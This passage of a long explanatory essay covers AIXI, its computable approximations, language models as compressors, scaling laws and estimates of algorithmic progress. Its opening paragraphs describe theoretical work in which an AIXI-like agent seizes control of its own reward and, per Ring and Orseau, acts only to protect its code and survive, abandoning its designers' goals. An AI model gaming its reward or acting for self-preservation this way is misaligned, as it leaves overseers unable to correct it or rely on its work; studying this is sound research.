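The agent may find a way to get the reward without doing the task. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a perfect agent with complete control over its rewards would simply give itself the maximum all the time, which they compare to taking drugs. In 2012 Hutter thought AIXI would probably not do this, because an agent that neglected everything else would soon die and lose its future rewards.

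Mark Ring and Orseau studied this case in 2011. They imagined an agent, closely modelled on AIXI, that can change its own inputs and whose code the environment can alter. They found that under reasonable assumptions it behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. It can give itself as much reward as it likes, so it only has to protect its code. This supports Hutter's view that the agent would care about staying alive, but it also implies that the agent would stop doing what its designers wanted.

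This objection to the definition is weaker than it looks, because an agent that is very good at getting reward is still very capable, even if it is dangerous or useless to its owners. Legg and Hutter also suggest fixing the problem by making the goal a separate system that sets the reward based on the state of the environment. The Gödel machine accepts any utility function that someone can write down formally. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to pursue many other goals by scoring whole histories of actions and observations instead of adding up rewards.

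However, somebody still has to define the goal. This is easy for chess but harder for driving a car, which Hutter used in 2003 as an example of a problem that nobody had defined. Before AIXI's equation can be applied to driving, the designer has to specify how much a minute's delay matters relative to a slightly higher risk of hitting a cyclist.

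## Would enough computing power turn the formula into a working machine?

No computer can run AIXI exactly, however fast it is. The equation sums over infinitely many programs, though a computer could leave out the long ones, which have tiny weights. The main obstacle is that some short programs never finish. Suppose a program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and prints a 1 when it finds one. Nobody knows whether it will ever print anything. No general method can answer this question for every program, and the equation depends on the answers because they determine which programs fit AIXI's experience.

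Hutter points out that a computer can still approach AIXI's choice. It can run every program a little longer in each round and update the weights, and it will eventually settle on the right action. But this is extremely slow, and nobody can tell when it has settled. So "enough computing power" has to mean enough for an approximation.

### AIXItl and what it costs

Hutter's own approximation, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits and stops each of them after t steps. Each program outputs an action and a rating, which is its estimate of the total future reward. AIXItl takes the action with the highest rating. A useless program could be chosen because it output a high rating, so AIXItl admits only programs that it can prove never give too high a rating. It looks for the proofs before it starts, by generating every string of a certain length and checking whether it is a valid proof.

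Hutter proved that, by these ratings, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits that has such a proof. If one of those programs is more intelligent than a human, he expects AIXItl to be too. He acknowledges that a program might choose well without being able to prove a good rating, and that AIXItl can switch programs in the middle of a plan, which is like asking one chess player to finish another's game.

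Each cycle takes about t × 2^l operations, because there are 2^l strings of l bits to try. If l is 1,000, which is only 125 characters of text, 2^l is about 10^301. Seth Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, calculated from the laws of physics that the universe can have performed at most 10^120 operations since it began. Even if each program ran for a single step, one decision by AIXItl would take about 10^181 times as many. With 10^120 operations, AIXItl could make one decision using programs of at most about 400 bits, or 50 characters.

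Better hardware hardly helps, because each extra bit of program length doubles the computation needed. A supercomputer that does 10^18 operations a second could run every 56-bit program for a million steps in one day. If the price of computing keeps halving every two and a half years, the same budget will cover programs one bit longer each time. Getting from 56 bits to 1,000 would take about 2,400 years, and physical limits would end the trend long before then.

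The search for proofs takes even more computation. Proofs are usually much longer than the programs they are about, and checking every 10,000-bit string would take about 10^3018 operations. AIXItl has to run this search only once, but it would never reach its first action.

### An approximation that runs on a workstation

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues built an agent that keeps the structure of AIXI's equation but replaces the two parts that can't be computed in practice. The agent is usually called MC-AIXI-CTW.

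Context-tree weighting (the CTW in the name) replaces the sum over all programs. A context tree predicts the next bit from the last few bits. Suppose the last two bits were 01, and a 1 has followed 01 nine times out of ten. The tree then gives another 1 a probability of (9 + ½) ÷ (10 + 1), or 86%. Some trees use more of the preceding bits than others, and nobody knows in advance which tree is best, so the method averages the predictions of all trees up to a maximum depth, giving simpler trees more weight. There are 458,330 trees with a depth of at most five bits, and each further level roughly squares the number. But the trees share most of their branches, so the work needed to compute the exact average grows only in proportion to the depth. For most of the games, the agent used up to 96 preceding bits.

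Monte Carlo tree search replaces the "max" and "Σ" steps, which would have to go through every possible future. In one game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, with four possible moves and 16 possible views of the walls. Looking eight moves ahead would mean considering at least 64^8 futures, or about 280 trillion. The agent instead plays out 500 imagined futures, using its context trees to generate the results. Most of these try moves that have turned out well so far or that the agent has rarely tried.

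The agent learned eight small games without being told the rules.

| Game | Average reward per cycle | Cycles of experience | Search time per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with four cells in a row | 0.50 | 5,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| Cheese maze | 1.28 | 2,500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Tiger | 1.12 | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Extended tiger | 3.97 | 50,000 | 12.6 seconds |
| Four-by-four grid | 0.24 | 25,000 | 0.3 seconds |
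| Noughts and crosses | 0.60 | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent | 0.25 | 10,000 | 2.5 seconds |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 0.06 | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |

These scores are at or near the best possible. In the tiger game, one door hides a pot of gold, with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, with a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and gives the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. After one report, opening the door that seems safe has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100, or −6.5. After two reports that agree, the chance of being right is 97% and the expected reward is about 6.7. The best strategy is to listen until one door has been reported safe two more times than the other, then open it, which earns about 1.08 per cycle on average. The agent averaged 1.12 over 5,000 cycles, so it must have learned a strategy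 very close to this and been slightly lucky.

It learned slowly, though, and needed half a million cycles to play noughts and crosses well against an opponent that moved at random. The games were also a weak test of planning. When Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a cruder method, most scores hardly changed, although the score in the extended tiger game fell from 3.97 to −0.97.

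The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent saw only nearby walls and whatever was in its line of sight. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts when a power pill had made them vulnerable, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors.

Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound, because its context trees would need too much experience. In 2015 DeepMind published a program that overcame this problem with a neural network. It learned 49 Atari games from the picture on the screen, without context trees or a search through possible futures. Veness and David Silver, who had both worked on the AIXI approximation, also worked on this program.

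### Language models as compressors

Neural networks can also stand in for the sum over programs. We can test how well they do this by using them to compress data. If a predictor gives the next symbol a probability p, arithmetic coding can store that symbol in about −log₂(p) bits. A symbol given a probability of 50% takes 1 bit, and one given 90% takes 0.15 bits. Training a language model to predict text is therefore the same as training it to compress text. Solomonoff's predictor could compress any data to about the length of the shortest program that produces it.

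In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how general this ability is. They used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to compress kinds of data it had barely been trained on. It reduced pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a format designed for images. It reduced recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, a format designed for sound.

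This is good evidence that a model trained mainly on text can pick up patterns in very different data while reading it, but it doesn't show that the model is a short program. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while each set of test data was one gigabyte. If the model is needed to unpack the files, it would have to compress about 930 gigabytes of photographs before its advantage over PNG made up for its size. Solomonoff's weights depend on the length of the program, so a model this large departs far from the theory.

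Smaller networks avoid the problem but lose some of the generality. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, trained networks with only millions of parameters on 165 gigabytes of text, images or sound. Some compressed data better than the standard formats, even counting the network's own size. But the networks generally did badly on types of data they had not been trained on.

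*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, goes further in this direction. Their network has about 76,000 parameters and no training before it sees a puzzle, which is a set of coloured grids with a hidden rule. It then searches for the most compact description of that one puzzle. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in the original ARC-AGI collection. Large language models do much better, but this is an impressive result for compression alone with so small a network.

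### Learning from random programs

Chinchilla learned from human writing, while Solomonoff's theory covers everything a computer can produce. Solomonoff weighted each program by the chance of producing it with coin tosses, so engineers can generate programs at random in the same way, run them and train a network on their outputs. A network that learned to predict these outputs perfectly would be a Solomonoff predictor.

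Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried this in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), using a programming language with seven instructions. They stopped each program after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols of output and trained each network on 64 million sequences. Larger networks predicted better, and the outputs of longer programs were harder to predict, as the theory implies.

They also trained networks on data from randomly chosen context trees, for which context-tree weighting is the best possible predictor. The largest Transformer (the type of network used in language models) learned from examples to predict as well as this method, which Veness and colleagues had programmed by hand.

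The other tests were less encouraging. Networks trained on random programs did only slightly better on 15 tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Transformers trained on sequences of 256 symbols failed on sequences of 1,024, which a true Solomonoff predictor could handle. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks are universal. A random program could in principle draw a cow or play chess, but the chance of generating one that does is extremely small.

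One remedy is to choose the programs less randomly. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that the theory allows this under mild conditions, chiefly that every program keeps some chance of being chosen. In their own programming language, this made interesting programs 137 times more common. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) builds on this idea with a similar language and a generator that searches for programs to train on. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) studies what makes artificial data useful for training, using grids of cells that follow simple local rules.

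### How good does the approximation have to be?

Training never produces a perfect predictor, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows that even a small shortfall can lead to many wrong predictions. Suppose the ideal predictor gives a certain opening of a sequence a probability of 2^−20, or about one in a million. A network could match the ideal predictor except after that opening, where it guesses the next 10,485 bits at random. Its average loss would be at most 0.01 bits worse than the ideal, because the opening is so rare in training. But in an environment that always starts with that opening, the network would get about half of those 10,485 bits wrong. If a 20-bit program generates the environment, the ideal predictor would make only about 20 mistakes.

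In general, a shortfall of η bits can add an error of about η × 2^K in an environment that takes a K-bit program to describe. The average extra error over all environments, weighted as in training, is only about η. This fits the behaviour of language models, which do very well on average but sometimes fail badly at unusual tasks. It also gives engineers a reason to add examples of rare but important tasks to the training data. AGI has to cover the full range of cognitive work, so good average performance is not enough.

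Researchers disagree about whether today's language models approximate Solomonoff induction. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, suggest that these models may be among the most practical approximations so far. Their argument requires that the network can represent the ideal predictor and that training finds it. They report that Falck and colleagues found systematic violations, in leading models, of a property that predictions based on Bayes' rule must have on certain kinds of data. They also accept that prediction alone has limits for an agent, which must also choose actions.

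*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the opposite side. It argues for running very large numbers of small machines and counting how often each output appears. This stays closer to Solomonoff's definition, but it works only for small objects, so researchers have to cut larger ones into pieces. Exhaustive search is infeasible here for the same reason as in AIXItl.

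### Three claims about formula and compute

People who think AGI needs only a formula and enough compute could mean any of three things.

They could mean that the formula would suffice if compute were unlimited. AIXItl partly supports this claim, because with enough compute it can match whatever a program can achieve and justify within some limits. The objections about the choice of universal computer, the agent's place in its world and the choice of goal still apply. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't affect when AGI will arrive, since nobody will ever have 10^181 universes' worth of computing.

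They could also mean that the formula helps people design systems that can run on real computers. It did help with MC-AIXI-CTW and the networks trained on random programs. It has probably influenced the leading companies too. Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on universal intelligence under Hutter before he co-founded DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a 2023 lecture that he thinks of learning from unlabelled data as compression. But the formula may have helped people explain language models more than build them, since engineers could have trained networks to predict the next word without ever hearing of Solomonoff, and much of the theory connecting such networks to his work came later.

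The boldest claim is that a short, efficient program for AGI exists but nobody has found it yet. John Carmack, the programmer best known for the video game *Doom*, holds a version of this view. In 2022, the year he founded an AGI company, he said on Lex Fridman's podcast that the code for AGI would be tens of thousands of lines, not millions, so one person could conceivably write it. He has also guessed that fewer than six key insights are missing.

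### How short could the program be?

The usual argument for a short program rests on the human genome. It has about 3.1 billion letters of four kinds, so at two bits per letter it takes up about 775 megabytes. Carmack has estimated that only about 40 megabytes of that concern the brain. The instructions for building a brain that can learn to do science therefore take up far less space than Chinchilla.

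But the genome does not contain what an adult knows. People spend decades learning from the world and from each other, so the argument supports the idea that a program for a learner could be short, though the learner would still need a great deal of data and compute. Language models already fit this pattern. nanoGPT, published by the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy, can train a model like the smallest version of GPT-2 with about 600 lines of code, not counting software libraries. The genome also needs a living cell to read it, so a complete description would have to include how the cell works.

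Even if the program is short by a programmer's standards, it may be very hard to find. At 40 characters a line, 30,000 lines of code come to nearly 10 million bits. The number of possible programs of that length has almost three million digits, so AIXItl could not feasibly search them all.

Evolution shows that intelligence can arise without blind search. Cotra estimated that nervous systems have performed about 10^41 FLOP over the history of life, which is far less than 2 to the power of 10 million. Natural selection could produce intelligence because it kept partial successes and built on them. Engineers can do the same, and they can also reason about which changes are likely to help.

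Hutter is less confident that there is a short cut. His example is Ω, a number whose first n binary digits are enough to work out whether any program of up to n bits ever stops. A few thousand of those digits would settle many open questions in mathematics, including whether the program that looks for an exceptional even number ever prints its 1. But no program can calculate all the digits of Ω, so a short string can contain knowledge that is extremely hard to obtain. If evolution stored something similar in our genes, an efficient program exists, but nobody could derive it from a simple definition of intelligence. Hutter raises this only as a possibility, and there is no direct evidence for it.

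### Is the efficient approximation the missing insight?

Hutter says his theory reduces AI to "(mere) computational questions", but he thinks it will almost certainly be very difficult to remove the factor 2^l without losing universality. His example of RSA encryption shows how hard those questions can be. Anyone can know the product of two large prime numbers, but only someone who knows the primes can read the messages. AIXI would need very little experience to break the code, because a short program can find the primes and AIXI's equation ignores how long a program takes to run. The only difficulty for a real machine is the time that program would take.

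Part of the answer may be to replace search with knowledge. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* gives the time a universal search needs to find a solution as 2^ℓ × T, where T is the time the solution takes to run and ℓ is the length of its description in bits. Learning reduces ℓ because the system can give a short name to any piece of code that has often been useful, which shortens every solution that uses it. If experience shortens a description from 1,000 bits to 60, 2^ℓ falls from about 10^301, which no improvement in hardware could make manageable, to about 10^18, which a large computer can handle.

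But training can fail to find a good solution even when its objective favours one. Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, designed a training objective that rewards networks for having a short description. On an algorithmic task, the objective favoured a simple solution that worked well on new cases, but standard training methods, starting from random settings, failed to find it.

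The efficient approximation is probably most of what was missing when Hutter published his equation, and finding it may take one idea or a hundred. Neither believers in the formula nor the hardware-only camp can count the ideas still to come. The formula does provide a unit of measurement, which the hardware-only camp says is lacking. Researchers can measure in bits how well a system predicts a given body of data, and they can see the figure improve from one system to the next. They don't know what figure a human-level system would reach, and Li and Teng's result means that a good average can hide serious failures. How useful the unit is for forecasting depends on whether systems become more generally able as their prediction errors fall, which only experiments can settle.

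## Did large language models show that computing power was what mattered?

After 2020, AI companies trained each generation of language models with much more compute than the last. Prediction errors fell about as fast as researchers expected, and the models could do more and more. Many people concluded that compute had been the main thing AI was missing.

Richard Sutton had already made a similar argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good results), wrote that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers built their own knowledge into their programs, which helped for a while. Then computing got cheaper, and programs that relied on search or learning overtook theirs. In a speech recognition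 competition in the 1970s, for example, some entrants programmed in what they knew about words and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants who used statistical methods that did much more calculation.

Sutton's claim would be wrong if a system built from human knowledge stayed ahead for decades while computing got cheaper, or if search and learning stopped improving with more compute. But he sets no deadline, so anyone whose general method is losing can reply that it needs more time. He also chose his four fields after he knew the results. He doesn't say when anyone will find the right general method, so his lesson is compatible with milestones other than hardware, which could include a new way to learn from large amounts of compute.

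The scaling hypothesis, which the independent writer Gwern Branwen set out in 2020 after OpenAI presented GPT-3, is bolder. It holds that once people have a type of network that can make use of a lot of compute, they can get ever more sophisticated abilities just by training larger versions on more data. The hypothesis would be false if errors stopped falling as networks grew, if errors fell but new abilities stopped appearing, or if further progress needed new ideas as well as size.

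### What ten times the compute buys

A scaling law is a fitted equation that predicts a model's error from its size, its training data and its compute. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022, after training more than 400 language models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later corrected the constants.

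| Symbol | Meaning | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|
| L | The loss, or prediction error: the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next | |
| N | The number of parameters in the model | |
| D | The number of tokens (words or parts of words) it trains on | |
| E | The loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly | 1.8172 |
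| A and α | A sets how much loss a limited number of parameters adds, and α sets how fast that part shrinks as N grows | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| B and β | The same for a limited amount of data | 2085.43 and 0.3658 |

Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the points on a published chart and found that the original constants fitted them badly. Most of the mismatch came from DeepMind rounding the constants for publication. The rest arose because its fitting program had stopped too early, as DeepMind's researchers confirmed. The original constants implied that a model should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind had trained its own model, Chinchilla, on 20. The corrected constants also give about 20.

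Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The best way to use ten times as much compute is to increase parameters and data by a factor of about √10, or 3.16, each.

| | Chinchilla | 10 times the compute | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion | 700 billion |
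| Tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Loss that always remains | 1.817 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Loss from limited parameters | 0.082 | 0.055 | 0.037 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.075 | 0.049 | 0.032 |
| Total loss | 1.974 | 1.921 | 1.886 |

Ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss that compute can remove, but only 2.7% of the total loss. The typical probability that the model gives to the right token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%. The next tenfold increase removes about a third of the removable loss that remains, so each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and reduces the loss by less.

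The formula's predictions get worse further outside the range it was fitted to. The standard error of E alone is 0.03, more than half of the 0.053 reduction in loss from ten times the compute. *Skaling* (2026), which proposes a newer formula, tests the Chinchilla formula on several sets of training runs. The Chinchilla formula's errors were roughly three to seven times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. Still, loss has kept falling as compute has grown by many orders of magnitude, so this part of the scaling hypothesis has held up well.

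### Predictable error, unpredictable abilities

Nobody can work out from a loss of 1.921 whether a model can add. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of abilities that they called emergent, meaning that larger models had them, small models didn't, and nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models. On three-digit addition, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then scores rose sharply. On a large collection of exam questions, models trained with less than about 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much did far better.

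If abilities appear like this, a forecaster can predict the loss of next year's model quite precisely without knowing what the model will be able to do.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that most of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets a point only if every digit is right. If its chance of getting each digit right is p, its chance of getting the point is p^5.

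| Chance of getting each digit right | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting all five right | 0.2% | 3% | 17% | 59% | 90% |

A model that improves steadily digit by digit will seem to learn addition suddenly if only fully correct answers count. When Schaeffer and his colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the jumps turned into smooth curves. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities in one large benchmark appeared under two strict scoring rules.

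This explains many of the jumps, but the strict scores are often the ones that matter, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong and a program with one wrong line may not run. The useful part of the reply is its method, which is to measure something that changes smoothly with scale, extrapolate it from small models, and convert the result into the strict score. This works only if someone knows in advance what to measure.

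Attempts to predict a model's performance from the computing power used to train it have had mixed results. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's loss, and its success rate on a set of programming problems, from much smaller training runs. On another task, scores had been getting worse as models grew, but GPT-4 unexpectedly reversed the trend. David Owen found in 2024 that forecasts across a tenfold increase in compute were off by about 6 percentage points for the average score on a collection of hard tasks, and by 18 points for individual tasks.

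Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, cite Owen for one reason: scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve and are especially hard to forecast before the steep part begins. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues found a partial remedy. They gave small models extra training on a task, which made the jump in scores appear earlier, and used this to predict when ordinary models would make the same jump. But they could predict only as far as models with about four times the compute.

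Forecasters can therefore predict averages a fairly short way ahead, but it is much harder to predict from scale a single striking ability, the kind people usually propose as a milestone.

### Hardware, spending and algorithms

Effective compute grows when hardware gets cheaper, companies spend more or algorithms improve. The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The amount of computation a dollar buys has grown only about 1.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI data cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Dividing the first figure by the second implies that spending has grown about 3.8-fold a year.

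| | Growth per year | Share of total growth (on a logarithmic scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation per dollar | 1.3-fold | About a tenth |
| Spending on the largest training runs | 3.8-fold | About half |
| Algorithms, at the most cited estimate | 3-fold | About two fifths |

So the trend that the classic hardware forecasts extrapolated accounts for only about a tenth of the growth. Most of the increase in compute came from companies deciding to spend more. Both the money and the chips can be counted, but nobody could have predicted the spending from chip prices alone, because it depends on what investors expect AI to be able to do. Spending also can't grow at this rate for long, since a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $80 billion after five years.

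### How fast do algorithms improve?

Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure. Published estimates of how much it cuts the compute required range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

The most cited estimate, about threefold, comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. They estimated how much less training compute later language models needed to predict text as well as earlier ones, using models from 2012 to 2023. The estimate covers only pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

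In 2025 Ho and colleagues got a central estimate of about sixfold from benchmark results. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three families of Meta's LLaMA models, chosen because models within a family share the same training method and differ mainly in compute. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

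The estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends on k, which differed between the three families. It was 0.18 for the first, 0.20 for the second and 0.12 for the third, which gives rates of about 5, 4 and 20. A lower k gives a higher rate because, if compute adds less capability, more of the progress must come from algorithms. Allowing for the remaining uncertainty, Ho and colleagues give a range from 1 (no progress at all) to 50.

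The highest of the three main estimates, 16-fold to 60-fold a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The post tracks, from 2023 to 2025, the least compute that any model had needed to reach each of several scores on an index of benchmarks. The median rate was 16-fold and a weighted average was close to 60-fold, but the rates for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. A commenter suspected that two unusually inefficient models explained the result. Without them, the median was still 16-fold and the average was 44-fold.

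The post measures catching up, which is easier than getting ahead because a later model can learn from the outputs of an earlier and stronger one, a technique called distillation. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, a small model kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Distillation also explains part of the gap between the estimates, since the threefold figure covers only pre-training. The catch-up rate is useful for estimating how soon a small company could copy a leading model, but less useful for estimating when the leaders will reach AGI.

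Even the threefold figure may be too high. Parker Whitfill pointed out that it assumes every laboratory has equally good algorithms at any given time. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best algorithms, the calculation can confuse the effects of the two, and the true rate could be much lower. The Epoch AI post, whose author had worked on that estimate, calls the criticism potentially devastating. Its own best guess, which includes training after pre-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between 2 and 50.

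The width of that range matters less while compute is growing fivefold a year. At a rate of 2, effective compute grows tenfold a year and takes six years to grow a millionfold. At a rate of 50, it takes two and a half years.

### How much of the progress depends on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where the gains came from. At threefold a year, algorithms should have become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed modern improvements from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, these improvements gave less than a tenfold gain. With others from the literature added, the total was still less than a hundredfold.

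They found most of the missing gain by comparing two types of network at different scales. An LSTM, the leading type for language before 2017, reads one word at a time and carries a summary forward. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with each other at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute of a large model in 2023, they estimated that switching from the LSTM to an early transformer gave a 352-fold gain.

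Chinchilla's balance between parameters and data multiplied the gain by another 3.7, because earlier advice had led to larger models trained on too little data. All other changes multiplied it by 2.6, bringing the total to about 3,400-fold. Measured in doublings, the two changes whose benefit grows with scale account for 88% of the gain.

This makes the rate of algorithmic progress depend on the baseline. Suppose companies keep the same transformer design and only train larger models each year. Their algorithms seem to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, which falls further behind as compute grows, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer. Part of what forecasters count as algorithmic progress may therefore be growth in compute, counted a second time.

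These results rest on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, while Chinchilla has about 2,400 times as many. Scale also doesn't easily explain why models kept improving in 2025, when the leading ones used little more training compute than before. Epoch AI thinks better data is a more likely explanation.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested this by combining model designs and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. The newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 FLOP, and they warn that large models may gain less from carefully chosen data because such models have room to learn from almost everything.

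Careful data selection doesn't fit the bitter lesson very well, since it relies partly on people's judgement about what to train a model on. Sutton does not think language models prove him right. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 that they depend on human knowledge and that he expects systems that learn from their own experience to replace them.

### Did anyone recognise the transformer?

The transformer, an idea rather than hardware, made the later language models possible. If people had recognised it in 2017 as a step toward AGI, the view that hardware provides the only recognisable milestones would have been wrong.

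Eight Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, mainly as a better way to translate. It attracted attention in the field, but the paper did not win a best-paper award at the conference where they presented it. Yudkowsky's essay on warning signs of AGI came out four months after the transformer and did not mention it. Ilya Sutskever has since said that he and his colleagues at OpenAI saw its importance the day after it appeared. OpenAI's use of it for the first GPT in 2018 supports his account. But they could have seen that the transformer was better than an LSTM without concluding that AGI was nearer.

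Gundlach and colleagues' result helps explain why so few people recognised the transformer's potential in 2017. Its advantage grows with compute, and much of that advantage did not show up in experiments of the size typical at the time. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might even do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. Researchers with small budgets would discard such methods.

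The transformer may have been good evidence that AGI was closer, but a careful forecaster could not have defended assigning it a high likelihood ratio at the time. By 2020, GPT-3 and the first scaling laws had made the case for one much stronger.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, is a better candidate. Engineers train such a model on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths problems. The model writes out its reasoning, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. It also learns to use more compute while it answers.

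Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much extra pre-training compute would have been needed to match the gains from reasoning models. Matching o1 on a set of difficult science questions would have taken about nine times the pre-training compute of GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, although o1 probably took less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o. Results on a few other benchmarks also suggested a roughly tenfold gain. A comparison of two Claude models suggested that about half of the gain came from the training and half from thinking longer. The gains were largest in fields like mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and about a tenth of benchmarks showed essentially no improvement.

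Before o1 appeared, Patel reported in *Will scaling work* that almost all the researchers he talked to at the big AI companies were confident they could get models to improve by judging their own reasoning. They couldn't tell him why, because the details were confidential. This is a general problem for milestones, because the people best placed to recognise one may not be free to say so, and outsiders can't easily tell justified confidence from hype.

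When o1 came out, OpenAI called it a new level of AI capability and restarted its model numbering at 1. Much of the press was slower to recognise this. In November 2024 several outlets reported that progress from larger models was slowing. On 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o1's much stronger successor, the *Wall Street Journal* ran a story about delays to GPT-5. Many people noticed reasoning models only in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released one that rivalled o1 and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

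Reasoning training became widely known as an important step in about four months, much faster than the transformer did. People recognised its importance from what it could do, without having to wait for larger models.

The statistics are less clear. Ho and colleagues found that the capability score of the best models began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024, five months before o1 came out. In simulations, their method could detect a real doubling of the rate within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulated histories in which nothing had changed. A forecaster could treat a detection as a reason to look more closely, but not as proof that a milestone had occurred.

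### A better model with less training compute

GPT-5 is the clearest evidence that training compute is not all that matters. It is better than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that it very likely took less compute to train. Until then, OpenAI had used roughly 100 times as much training compute for each whole-numbered generation as for the one before.

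GPT-5 was clearly better than GPT-4.5 on most benchmarks. On Ho and colleagues' scale it scored 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, a gap of about one year's progress. With their average value of k, OpenAI would have needed about 28 times GPT-4.5's compute to get the same improvement from compute alone. With the values for the individual LLaMA families, the figure ranges from 16 to over 100 times.

Epoch AI's explanation is that reasoning training was a better use of money. Companies had been using about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on later training. The new methods let a company reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training, so OpenAI focused on them and applied them to a smaller model. Using them on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experiments than OpenAI could manage.

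Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 is a smaller model. The final training run is only part of that total, and OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how GPT-4.5's disappointing results and GPT-5's smaller size nevertheless seemed to confirm headlines that making models larger no longer worked.

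The shift was also likely to be temporary. According to one estimate cited by Epoch AI, companies could increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match pre-training in eight months, and further growth would again require larger budgets.

Compute is hard to use as the only milestone because there are several kinds to watch. In 2025 the compute used in OpenAI's final training runs fell, while its total spending grew rapidly.

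### Did compute produce the methods, or did the methods make compute useful?

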